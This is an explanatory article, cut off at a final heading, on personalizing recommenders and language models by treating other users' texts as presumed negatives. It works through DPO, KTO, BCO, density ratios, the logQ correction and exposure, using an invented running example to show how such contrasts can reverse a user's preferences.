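# Learning one person's preferences by contrast with other people

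## What is learning by contrast with other people?

Learning by contrast with other people is one way to personalize a computer system, such as a product recommender or a language model, so that it fits one person instead of its average user. The system compares what the person has written, bought or clicked with what others have, and uses the difference as evidence of what that person wants. In its strongest form, the method treats everything the person does as something they like and everything other people do as something they dislike.

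A writing assistant might have a few hundred texts by one user, the target user, and many thousands by other users. The target user wants new drafts in their own style, but nobody has asked them what they dislike. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) built a setting of this kind from the posts of 50 bloggers, each with at least 200 posts to learn from. One test prompt gave a language model several posts by the target blogger and posts by three other bloggers, which were labeled "avoid these styles". It also included statistics for both sets of posts, such as average sentence length and the most common function words. The instruction to avoid those styles came from the experimenter, and the target bloggers had said nothing against the three other bloggers.

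The posts by the three other bloggers are presumed negatives, which are texts or items that a method counts as rejected although the target user never rejected them. A presumed negative that the target user would like is a false negative. Whether the method is any good depends on how often false negatives occur and how much harm they do.

### Why anyone wants negative examples

A model that sees only one person's texts learns mostly what nearly all texts share, such as grammar, greetings and keeping to the subject. Positive examples also don't show where a person's taste stops. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) makes this point about recommender systems. A complaint like "too sweet for my taste" shows where that limit is, but a record that someone passed over a product doesn't give the same information.

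Personal histories seldom contain such complaints. In the usual format, which *PrefReward* (2026) sets out, a user's history is a list of past prompts, each paired with the one text the user wrote in response, so every entry is a positive example. Services that do let people object get few objections. *Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (2021) reports that explicit negative feedback was minimal and came mostly from very specific circumstances. Negative examples for one particular person therefore have to come from somewhere else, and other people's texts are already available.

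### Three uses of other people's data

One way to use other users' texts is as presumed negatives. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this most simply in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*. They give the target user's texts a thumbs-up and a random sample of other users' texts an implicit thumbs-down, normally in equal numbers. They then try to correct for preference overlap, the tastes and standards that the target user shares with other users.

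Other people's data can also serve as a baseline for describing the target user. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) compares a user with others, has a language model summarize the differences, and puts the summary into the prompt when the assistant writes for that user. *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose the dimensions on which to compare people, whereas earlier methods used a fixed list. Neither method needs to treat anyone's text as a bad example. The same data can be both a baseline and a set of negatives, though, as in Sawant's prompt, which supplied comparative counts and told the model to avoid the other styles.

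The remaining use of other people's data is as a starting estimate, until the system has enough data from the target user. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, argue that feedback from any one person will be sparse and that there are far too many possible answers to explore with a single user, so a system has to learn from earlier, similar users how to adapt to a new one. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, likewise recommend using data from groups of people with similar preferences. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), a user the system knows nothing about gets a generic embedding, a list of numbers that represents an unspecified user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) states the assumption behind these approaches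 most openly, which is that each user has a hidden preference vector drawn independently from one unknown population distribution. If that holds, data from every earlier user give the system some information about the next one.

The same fact can lead to opposite advice under these different uses. Suppose nearly everyone opens emails with a greeting. If the assistant treats other people's emails as presumed negatives, each greeting in them is a small reason to drop greetings. If it treats them as a starting estimate, each greeting is a reason to include one. If it treats them as a baseline, the greetings give no reason either way, because a habit the target user shares with everyone else does not appear in a list of differences.

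### Preference, behaviour and what a person could have chosen

A preference here means how a person would rank the options if they saw and considered them all. No system observes this ranking directly. *UPSHIFT* (2026) models it as a utility that exists in the user's judgment, and infers it from the messages people send after an unsatisfactory answer. It assumes that a correction raises the expected utility of the next answer. This may not hold in every conversation, since the model may misunderstand the correction, or the follow-up may move on to the next part of the task.

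Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or written texts, from which a system infers a person's preferences without asking. Xie and colleagues distinguish systems that replicate a user's behaviour from systems that cater to the user's preferences. Behaviour and preferences can differ. For example, someone who writes long, wandering emails may want an assistant to write short ones.

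Exposure is whether the person saw an option and so could have chosen it. The choice set is the options the person was choosing among. The Twitter engineers distinguish posts that the system showed and the user ignored from posts that the system never showed. They note that even the ignored posts are only weak evidence of dislike, because people skip things for many reasons unrelated to relevance.

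The contrast is even odder for written texts. A person reviewing a novel starts with an empty box and could type anything. They did not consider other people's reviews and reject them, and quite possibly never read them, so giving those reviews a thumbs-down records a comparison the person never made.

### Learning from pairs

The training methods that contrastive personalization borrows were designed for comparisons that did take place. Somebody sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The standard description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the gap between the scores:

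$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only differences between scores are meaningful. To estimate the scores, one collects many choices and finds the scores that make those choices most probable.

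The older recipe for training a language model on such data has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that predicts the scores. They then tune the language model by reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model that training started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the penalized problem. The best possible model takes the probability that the reference model gives to each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

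$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference model. The last term comes from the rescaling and depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers to one prompt and cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log of the trained model's probability over the reference model's, is the implicit reward. It depends only on how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become twice as probable since training began has an implicit reward of about 0.07, whether it went from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

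DPO then puts the implicit rewards of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the largest effect.

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) apply the implicit reward directly to personalization in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*. They first fine-tune a model on one user's data, which means continuing its training on those texts, and then steer it towards wording with a high implicit reward as it writes. Across five writing tasks, they report an average gain of 10.57% in ROUGE-L, a measure of how much a draft's word sequence overlaps with what the user wrote.

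DPO needs a losing answer, $y_l$, for each prompt. Ma and colleagues point out that a personal history has no second, worse answer to the same prompt, so the developer must create one. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of losing texts on Amazon book reviews, but the results don't settle which is better. Plain DPO scored 0.360 on ROUGE-1, which counts overlapping single words, when the losing text was another user's real review, and 0.332 when a language model had written it. However, two other ways of choosing pairs, and the method the paper proposes, all scored higher on ROUGE-1 with the machine-written losing texts.

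### Learning from single thumbs

A second family of methods trains on single answers instead of pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and these labels are cheaper and more plentiful than rankings. Because each answer is labelled on its own, KTO compares its implicit reward with a reference point, roughly the average implicit reward of the model's current answers. Training pushes desirable answers above that point and undesirable ones below it. Answers already far from the point in either direction have less effect on training, which protects the model against some mislabelled examples but also makes it ignore some that are merely hard. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes people as judging gains and losses from a reference point.

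To check whether KTO depended on paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt from a conversation dataset, which removed 72% of the training data. The resulting model won 63% of its comparisons with the dataset's target answers, while a model trained with DPO on the full pairs won 60%. The difference is within the margin of error, but matching DPO with so much less data is still a good result.

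Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a reason why single marks can do the work of pairs. Their method, BCO, trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier to tell thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down answers, with the implicit reward as the classifier's score. They prove that

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log \sigma(r_w) \;-\; \log \sigma(-r_l)$$

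The left side is the DPO loss for a pair, and the right side is the classifier's loss on the same two answers taken separately. With rewards of 1 and −1, the two sides are 0.13 and 0.63. The classifier's loss is always higher than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on the DPO loss. BCO narrows the gap by measuring rewards from the midpoint between the average thumbs-up and thumbs-down rewards.

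The proof requires both sets of answers to come from the same mix of prompts, which matters a good deal for personal data. Jung and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes well and codes badly, so its thumbs-up examples are mostly writing requests and its thumbs-down examples are mostly coding requests. They reweight the thumbs-down examples to compensate. Sets that come from different people can have the same problem. If the target user reviews cookbooks and the other users mostly review thrillers, a classifier can separate the two sets quite well by subject and learn little about style.

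In the original KTO and BCO methods, a thumbs-down means that someone judged an answer to be poor. Ma and colleagues use the same methods, but their thumbs-down examples are texts that the target user has not judged.

### A running example

A small example with invented numbers shows what that swap does. In it, an assistant can answer plainly, with jokes, or at rambling length. Everyone has seen and considered all three kinds of answer, so the percentages reflect what people prefer rather than which kinds they have seen.

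| Share of picks | Plain | Joking | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target user | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Other users | 80% | 5% | 15% |

If the Bradley-Terry rule for choices between two options also holds for choices among three, the target user prefers plain answers to joking ones by two to one, and joking answers to rambling ones by three to one. The other users, taken together, also like plain answers best, but they prefer rambling answers to joking ones by three to one. We can read the target user's ranking from the first row alone, without contrasting it with the other users' choices.

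In one example, 100 picks from the target user count as thumbs-up and 100 from the other users count as thumbs-down. Joking answers get 30 up and 5 down, and rambling answers get 10 up and 15 down. Plain answers, which the target user likes best, get 60 up and 80 down.

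## What does the contrast measure?

A classifier trained on those 200 picks has to use only the kind of answer to predict who made each pick. The target user made 60 of the 140 picks of plain answers, so the best estimate is a 43% chance that a plain answer was the target user's pick. The chance is 86% (30 of 35) for a joking answer and 40% (10 of 25) for a rambling one. The classifier therefore marks a plain answer as probably someone else's, even though the target user picks plain answers more often than the other two kinds combined.

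Here the training has correctly taught the model to identify who made a pick, which is a different task from predicting what the target user likes. A short derivation shows how much the two tasks differ.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

Let $p_t(y)$ be the share of the target user's data that consists of option $y$, and $p_o(y)$ the share for other users. The developer supplies $\nu$ examples from other users for each example from the target user. Of all the examples of $y$ in the mixture, the fraction that comes from the target user is then

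$$P(\text{target} \mid y) = \frac{p_t(y)}{p_t(y) + \nu\, p_o(y)}$$

The classifier gives each option a score $s$, which the logistic curve $\sigma$ turns into a probability. Its average loss on option $y$ is proportional to

$$-p_t(y)\log\sigma(s) \;-\; \nu\, p_o(y)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)$$

A higher score lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope of the whole expression is $(p_t + \nu p_o)\,\sigma(s) - p_t$, which is zero when $\sigma(s)$ equals the fraction above. Solving for the score gives

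$$s(y) = \log\frac{p_t(y)}{p_o(y)} - \log \nu$$

The first term is the log of the density ratio, which is how often the target user chooses something divided by how often other users do. The second term is the same for every option, so it shifts the cutoff between "theirs" and "not theirs" without changing the order of the options. With five examples from other users for each one from the target user, the classifier's probability that a joking answer came from the target user falls from 86% to 55%. With ten, it falls to 38%, and the classifier attributes every kind of answer to somebody else.

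In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) turn this fact into a method for learning a complicated probability distribution. They train a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise, and prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the best solution recovers the real distribution. This works because they chose the noise and know its distribution, so they can combine it with the learned difference between data and noise to work out the distribution of the data. Contrastive personalization uses other people's texts in place of the noise. It recovers the target user's own distribution only if it combines the learned difference with the distribution of those texts.

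The proof requires the noise to cover every region where there are data, and personal data can easily break this condition. If the target user is the only person in the sample who writes limericks, the density ratio for limericks has a zero in the denominator, so a single limerick makes the ideal score infinite. In real training the score stays finite, but its size depends on the training settings and is a poor measure of how much the user likes limericks.

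Noise that differs greatly from the data causes problems even where the proof applies. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggest that it may make the classification too easy for the model to learn much about the structure of the data, and they recommend noise that resembles the data. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes estimating ratios between very different distributions as a long-standing challenge. The same problem can arise in personalization. If a blogger ends every post with the same phrase, that phrase alone identifies the posts, and a classifier that relies on it can reach a low loss without learning much else about the blogger's style.

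More data from other users makes the estimate of the density ratio more precise, but it doesn't bring the ratio any closer to being a ranking of what the user likes. Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that, for large samples and noise with the same distribution as the data, the squared error is about twice the theoretical minimum with equal amounts of noise and data, and 1.1 times the minimum with ten times as much noise as data. This result holds for models whose probabilities already sum to one.

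### The same quantity under another name

Statisticians have an older name for the log of this ratio when the denominator covers the whole population. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. For a user $u$ and an item $i$ it is

$$\text{PMI}(u,i) = \log\frac{P(u,i)}{P(u)\,P(i)} = \log\frac{P(i \mid u)}{P(i)}$$

The right-hand side is the log of the ratio of the user's rate of choosing the item to everyone's rate. With thousands of users, including this user in "everyone" hardly changes the ratio.

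Skip-gram with negative sampling, a popular method for representing words as lists of numbers, learns to separate pairs of words that occur near each other from randomly drawn pairs. Levy and Goldberg (2014) show in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that its scores amount to the PMI of a word and its context, shifted by a constant. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) gives that constant as the log of the number of negative samples per positive sample, which is the $\log \nu$ of the derivation above. *Pseudo-Implicit Feedback for Alleviating Data Sparsity in Top-K Recommendation* (2019) applies the same technique to recommenders and estimates the PMI of users and items by contrasting observed pairs with random items.

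Levy and Goldberg also looked at word representations trained by noise-contrastive estimation. These learn the log probability of a word given its context, again shifted, rather than PMI. Negative sampling and noise-contrastive estimation both use random words as negatives, but only noise-contrastive estimation includes the frequency of those words in its formula, so the frequency cancels out of what the model learns. The model therefore learns how likely a word is in its context, whereas with negative sampling it learns how much more likely the word is there than elsewhere.

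### The running example, solved

This section's figures for the running example were calculated from the invented shares, not measured in an experiment. They assume that the model can give each option any score and that the samples match the true frequencies exactly, neither of which is true in real training.

| | Plain | Joking | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target user's share of picks | 60% | 30% | 10% |
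| Other users' share of picks | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Density ratio | 0.75 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Log of the ratio | −0.29 | 1.79 | −0.41 |
| Chance that a pick is the target user's | 43% | 86% | 40% |

A system that ranks answers by the density ratio would always choose a joking answer. It would rank the target user's favourite kind of answer second, barely ahead of the rambling answers that the user picks one time in ten.

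Training on pairs produces the same error as training on single thumbs. Suppose a developer matches each pick by the target user with a random pick by another user, and runs DPO with the target user's pick as the winner. Plain beats joking in 60% × 5%, or 3%, of all pairs, and joking beats plain in 30% × 80%, or 24%. Joking therefore wins eight of every nine pairs between the two, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives an eight-to-one preference for jokes, although the user prefers plain answers by two to one. The error is the same because the eight is the ratio for joking divided by the ratio for plain, 6 ÷ 0.75.

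When the target user prefers option A to option B, the density ratio reverses that order exactly when other users prefer A by an even larger factor. Here the target user favours plain over joking by two to one and the others favour it by sixteen to one, so the order flips. The order of joking and rambling survives because the others have the opposite preference, but the contrast exaggerates the target user's preference from three to one to nine to one. If other users were indifferent between two options, the contrast would leave the target user's preference unchanged. The contrast therefore weakens or reverses preferences that the target user shares with others, and the damage is worst for things that the target user likes and nearly everyone else likes even more.

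A milder contrast can still flip the order. Let each option's score be

$$\log p_t(y) - a \log p_o(y)$$

where $a$ sets how much the other users count. At $a = 0$ the score gives the target user's own ranking, and at $a = 1$ it is the log of the density ratio. Plain and joking tie when $\log 2 = a \log 16$, so when $a = 0.25$. Any weight above a quarter puts jokes first. Plain answers fall behind rambling ones too once $a$ passes about 1.07. The tipping point depends entirely on the shares, and a developer who does not know the user's preferences can't calculate it in advance.

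### When the contrast does no harm

So far the ratio has served as a final score. A language model trained with DPO or one of its relatives uses it differently, because its implicit reward measures a change from the reference model. If training drives that reward to the log of the density ratio, apart from a constant, DPO's relation between rewards and probabilities gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_t(y)}{p_o(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

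If the reference model writes exactly as other users do and $\beta$ is 1, the other users' distribution cancels and the trained model matches the target user. In the example, multiplying the reference model's shares by the ratios gives the target user's shares of 60% (80% × 0.75), 30% (5% × 6) and 10% (15% × 0.67). The low score for plain answers does no harm because the model started out giving too many of them. This multiplication by the known baseline is the second half of noise-contrastive estimation.

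But the terms no longer cancel if $\beta$ changes. A $\beta$ of 0.5, for example, penalizes drift from the reference model less, and the formula then squares the ratio before multiplying.

| Trained model's answers | Plain | Joking | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from other users' habits, $\beta = 2$ | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Starts from other users' habits, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Starts from other users' habits, $\beta = 0.5$ | 19% | 78% | 3% |
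| Starts from an even three-way split, $\beta = 1$ | 10% | 81% | 9% |

A high $\beta$ leaves the model partway between the other users and the target user. A low $\beta$ overshoots, so the model jokes more than twice as often as the target user would want. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 in the earlier illustration of DPO, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, and jokes make up more than 99.999% of the answers. No real training run would get that far, because it sees a limited number of examples and stops early. These calculations also let the constant in the reward take whatever value fits, while KTO and BCO set it by their own rules. Even so, the harder the training pushes the model, the more it should favour whatever is unusual about the user.

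The starting point matters as much as $\beta$. Ma and colleagues begin each user's training from a model already tuned to the task on data that exclude that user. This should be fairly close to the favourable case, in which the reference model writes like other users. A developer might instead fine-tune on the target user's own texts first and then apply the contrast. If the first stage works perfectly, the model already matches the target user. Multiplying by the ratio then gives 19%, 78% and 3%, the same result as squaring the ratio in the favourable case.

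The ratio can also appear when a model generates text. For instance, Bu and colleagues' decoding rule favors words with a high ratio between two models' probabilities. A different remedy is to change the loss, as Ma and colleagues do with a positive-unlabeled correction that subtracts an estimate of the shared part.

### Popular items as everyone's negatives

Recommender engineers faced this problem years before anyone tried the method on language models. Many large recommenders use a two-tower model, in which one neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each item. The dot product of the two lists is the score for that user and item. Ideally, training would compare the item the user chose with every other item in the catalogue, but with millions of items this takes too much computation.

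The substitute is in-batch negatives. A training batch might contain 1,000 clicks, each by a different user. For each user, the clicked item is the positive example, and the items that the other 999 people clicked serve as negatives. The computer has already processed those items, so reusing them takes almost no extra computation. But a song that accounts for 1% of all clicks appears about ten times in every batch, and each time it serves as a negative for nearly everybody else. A song with one click in 100,000 appears in about one batch in a hundred. Training therefore lowers the popular song's score far more often, merely because many people like it.

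The standard remedy is the log-frequency correction, which engineers call logQ. If $Q(i)$ is the probability that item $i$ turns up as a negative, training uses the score $s(u,i) - \log Q(i)$ in place of $s(u,i)$, but the trained system ranks items by the unadjusted score $s(u,i)$. In the running example, the items are the three kinds of answer. Training pushes the adjusted score for plain answers towards the log of their density ratio, which is −0.29. Since $\log Q$ for plain answers is $\log 0.8$, or −0.22, their unadjusted score has to be −0.51, the log of 60%. The same calculation gives the log of 30% for joking and the log of 10% for rambling. The unadjusted scores therefore reflect the target user's own frequencies, because the correction accounts for each item's popularity during training.

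In *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations*, Yi, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019) applied the correction to YouTube, where the system picks candidates from tens of millions of videos. Their main difficulty was knowing $Q$, because new videos arrive constantly and tastes shift. They devised a way to estimate each item's frequency from the stream of training data. The correction worked in offline experiments on two real datasets, and the system that used it improved recommendation quality in live A/B tests on YouTube. The live tests evaluated the whole retrieval system, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the correction.

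*Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logQ correction has become standard practice at companies such as Google, Pinterest and ByteDance, but leaves some bias. The usual derivation treats the clicked item as a random draw, like the negatives, although it is always present in its own comparison. The paper's refined version removes the clicked item from the sum over sampled items and weights each example by the model's current probability of getting it wrong, so examples the model already handles well count for less.

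They tested all three versions on a music streaming service that recorded more than 300 billion interactions in a year. Recall here is the share of a user's listening the next day that the system had placed among its top candidates.

| Number of candidates | No correction | Standard correction | Refined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| 1,000 | 31.3% | 43.1% | 46.2% |

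With 1,000 candidates, the standard correction recovers over a third more of what people went on to play than the uncorrected model does. The refined version adds another three points there but does worse than the standard one when only ten candidates count. Half the negatives in this test were in-batch items and half were random draws from the catalogue, which already reduced the popularity problem somewhat for the uncorrected model.

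### When the uncorrected ratio is the better choice

The music test scores a system on how well it predicts what people will play, and people play popular songs. A shop or a streaming service may want something else from its recommendations. A bookshop visitor probably knows about the current bestseller already, and showing it to everyone does little for the visitor who would love an obscure book. For the shop, "what does this person choose more than others do?" is quite close to the right question. Something similar is true of words. "The" occurs near almost every noun, so we learn nothing about a noun from seeing "the" near it. Levy and Goldberg found that a version of PMI improved results on two tests of word similarity.

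The best evidence for leaving the ratio uncorrected comes from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Debiased Candidate Generation in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, note that people can click only on what the old system showed them. Judged by total clicks, an item with 100 clicks from 1,000 showings looks ten times as good as one with 10 clicks from 50 showings, although the second gets twice as many clicks per showing. A model that accurately predicts clicks keeps favouring the first item. Zhou and colleagues prove that training with the uncorrected contrastive loss converges on click probability divided by exposure, provided that items appear as negatives as often as the old system showed them. This division caused the overshoot in the running example, but here it corrects for unequal exposure.

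In a small live test, users clicked on 3.85% of the recommendations from the uncorrected method, compared with 3.32% for a method with the log-frequency correction. The uncorrected method also recommended about twice as many distinct items to a random sample of users, 21.9 million compared with 10.8 million. An offline test on past clicks had shown almost no difference, with hit rates of 17.8% and 17.6%. The missing correction may not account for the whole gain, because the uncorrected method also drew its negatives differently, using a queue of recent clicks.

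Zhou and colleagues used click frequency in the denominator as a stand-in for exposure, reasoning that a well-tuned system mostly shows the items that people click. This is reasonable on a site where exposure differs enormously between items. But an item's clicks reflect both how often the system showed it and how much people liked it, so dividing by clicks removes both. In the running example, everybody has seen every kind of answer, so there is no exposure to correct for and the division removes only shared taste.

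The choice of test can decide which method looks better. Both papers compare their methods with SASRec, a standard model that predicts a person's next item from their earlier ones, on data from the games shop Steam. Khrylchenko and colleagues found that uncorrected in-batch negatives put the right game in the top 20 9.5% of the time, against 15.4% for SASRec's original training method. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, with the right game in the top 10 in 50.2% of cases, against 37.8% for SASRec. The first test ranks the right game against all the others in the catalogue. The second penalizes wrong guesses of popular games more heavily, and so rewards a model for ranking popular games lower. The papers also differ in how they trained their models and prepared the data, but the difference between the tests would be enough to produce such a reversal.

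The corrected score seems the better default for a writing assistant, because a draft needs ordinary features as well as distinctive ones. An email containing only the sender's quirks would read like a parody. The uncorrected ratio would suit tasks such as describing what sets a writer apart.

### Changing who is in the comparison

The ratio's denominator comes from the comparison group, so a developer can also change the result by choosing a different group. Suppose the system compares the target user only with people of similar taste, who pick plain answers 65% of the time, joking ones 25% and rambling ones 10%. The ratios become 0.92, 1.2 and 1. Joking still has the highest ratio, but by much less, and a training setting that squares the ratio now does little damage. Starting from the similar group's habits, it yields 54.6% plain, 35.5% joking and 9.9% rambling answers.

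Zhou and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2020 with Multi-CLRec, the second version of their method. It sorts items into 64 kinds of shopping intention and adds negatives from the kind the user is currently interested in. If someone is looking for shoes, the model compares their choice with other shoes as well as with the whole catalogue. The change raised total clicks on the platform by 3%.

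Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, apply a similarity filter to a recommender built on a language model. Their method, NAPO, gives each user a few random items that the user has no record of choosing, and treats these as negatives. Because a language model needs a separate computation for every negative, NAPO reuses the negatives and their scores across users in the same batch. It does so only between users with similar histories, on the reasoning that a score computed for a science fiction fan is of little use for someone who prefers romantic comedies. Unlike ordinary in-batch negatives, which are items that other users chose, the shared negatives are picked at random.

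NAPO picked the right book on Goodreads as its first choice 74.6% of the time, compared with 66.6% for S-DPO, an earlier method that uses several random negatives per example. When Ding and colleagues removed both the sharing of negatives and the similarity filter, NAPO's accuracy fell to 67.3% on Goodreads and from 69.6% to 65.5% on LastFM music data. These results show that the extra negatives help, but not how much the filter contributes. Sharing raised the effective number of negatives per user from three to 33, and adding more brought no further gain.

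NAPO's second safeguard uses a small conventional recommender to estimate how relevant the negatives are to the users. When it rates the negatives in a batch as relevant on average, they are more likely to be false negatives, so NAPO requires a smaller gap between them and the chosen item. Without this adjustment, the Goodreads figure drops to 72.4%.

An advantage of drawing negatives uniformly at random from the catalogue is that the density ratio then ranks items exactly by how often the user chooses them, because its denominator is the same for every item. On Steam, Khrylchenko and colleagues found that uniformly random negatives put the right game in the top 20 in 18.4% of cases, against 18.6% when comparing with the full catalogue. But most random items are easy to tell from the user's choices, so training often needs a great many of them.

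Text has no such neutral comparison. A computer can draw evenly from a catalogue because it is a finite list, but an even draw from all possible strings of words is gibberish. A model could tell gibberish from the target user's emails by grammar alone and would learn nothing about the user. The negatives therefore have to be real writing by other people, which brings their shared habits, such as greetings and tidy paragraphs, into the denominator.

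## When does not choosing something mean rejecting it?

In the running example, everyone had seen and considered all three kinds of answer, so the user's low share of rambling answers did reflect a weaker preference. With real records, we rarely know that people considered every option. If something is missing from a person's record, they may have rejected it, never come across it, or been saving it for later.

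Choosing one thing is good evidence of passing over another when five conditions hold:

- The person saw the other option.
- They considered it, which means that they weighed it on its merits.
- They could have chosen it, so it wasn't sold out, too expensive or beyond their abilities.
- Both options were answers to the same task.
- They had a reason to pick only one.

The last condition, that choosing one option must rule out the other, is the least obvious. Someone who needs one kettle and buys the red one has chosen it over the blue one. But playing one song tonight doesn't mean rejecting another, because the listener can play that one tomorrow.

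Now suppose the target user declines an invitation by email, and a developer uses a stranger's email as a presumed negative. As with the book reviews, the user neither saw nor considered the other person's text. They also may not have been able to write it, for example if it is in better French than theirs or mentions the stranger's sister's wedding. The task is the same only if the stranger was also declining something similar. Email comes closest to meeting the last condition, because people normally send only one reply.

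Even when all five conditions hold, the choice shows only that the buyer prefers the red kettle to the blue one. The buyer may still like the blue one very much. A DPO pair records just that preference, while a thumbs-down for KTO or BCO labels the blue kettle as bad, which is a stronger claim.

### How exposure changes the evidence

Whether an unchosen item was rejected depends on whether the person saw it. Suppose a person likes 300 of the 1,000 items in a catalogue and is equally likely to see items they would like and items they wouldn't. They take every liked item they see, and nothing else.

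Suppose a person would like 300 of 1,000 items and takes every one of those they see. If they see 5% of the items, they take 15 of the 300. They would also like 285 of the 985 items missing from their record, or 29%, so a missing item is almost no evidence that they wouldn't like it. If they see 95%, they take 285 and would like only 15 of the 715 missing items, or 2%, so a missing item is strong evidence that they wouldn't like it.

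More generally, let $\ell$ be the share of items the person likes, $e$ the exposure, and $t$ the chance that they take a liked item when they see it. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{\ell\,(1 - et)}{1 - \ell et}$$

An item's absence multiplies the odds that the person likes it by $1 - et$. If there was no exposure, as with a text the target user has never seen, the multiplier is 1, so absence doesn't change the odds.

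$t$ matters just as much as exposure. If the person takes only half of the liked items they see, at 95% exposure they would still like 18% of the missing items. A shopper who sees the whole catalogue but buys only one in twenty of the things they like would still like 29% of the missing items, the same figure as for 5% exposure. A reason to pick only one item turns a purchase into a real comparison, but it also makes the absence of any particular item a weak sign of dislike.

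The calculation favors the contrastive method by treating missing items as random draws from the catalogue. The other users' texts are not random, because somebody chose to write each one. Where their tastes overlap with the target user's, that user may like more of their texts than the base rate suggests.

### The set of options behind a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) presents a general way to describe what a choice is evidence for. It treats human behaviour as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, made to increase a hidden score called the reward. To interpret the behaviour, a robot needs the choice set $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into something the robot could do.

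Their off switch example makes this concrete. A person watching a robot can press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it corresponds to the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on. A press is therefore evidence that the person would rather have the robot stop than do what it was about to do. In the simplest version, the probability that the person picks option $c$ is

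$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The sum in the denominator covers every option in the choice set, so the same behaviour can be evidence for different preferences if the set changes. If the set holds only one option, its probability is 1 whatever its reward, so the robot learns nothing from seeing the person choose it.

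Options that nobody took can be informative under this model. In another of their examples, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. It can reasonably infer that people have been avoiding the carpet, because those who took the path presumably saw the carpet and could have crossed it to get to the same place. If someone laid the carpet this morning, its clean state isn't evidence of what anyone wants.

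The choice set is often implicit. When a person demonstrates a task, nobody shows them a list of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is choosing among all the demonstrations they could have given, but warn that this assumption is risky because the robot doesn't observe the set and may guess it wrong.

A defender of contrastive personalization could use this assumption to treat an email as a demonstration that the user prefers it to a stranger's, since they could have typed the stranger's email word for word. This inference would be fair for someone who weighs every possible email before writing one, but real writers consider a handful of phrasings at most. Even if they did weigh every email, each would appear once in the denominator, whereas popular habits appear many times in negatives drawn from other people's writing.

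### When the assumed options are wrong

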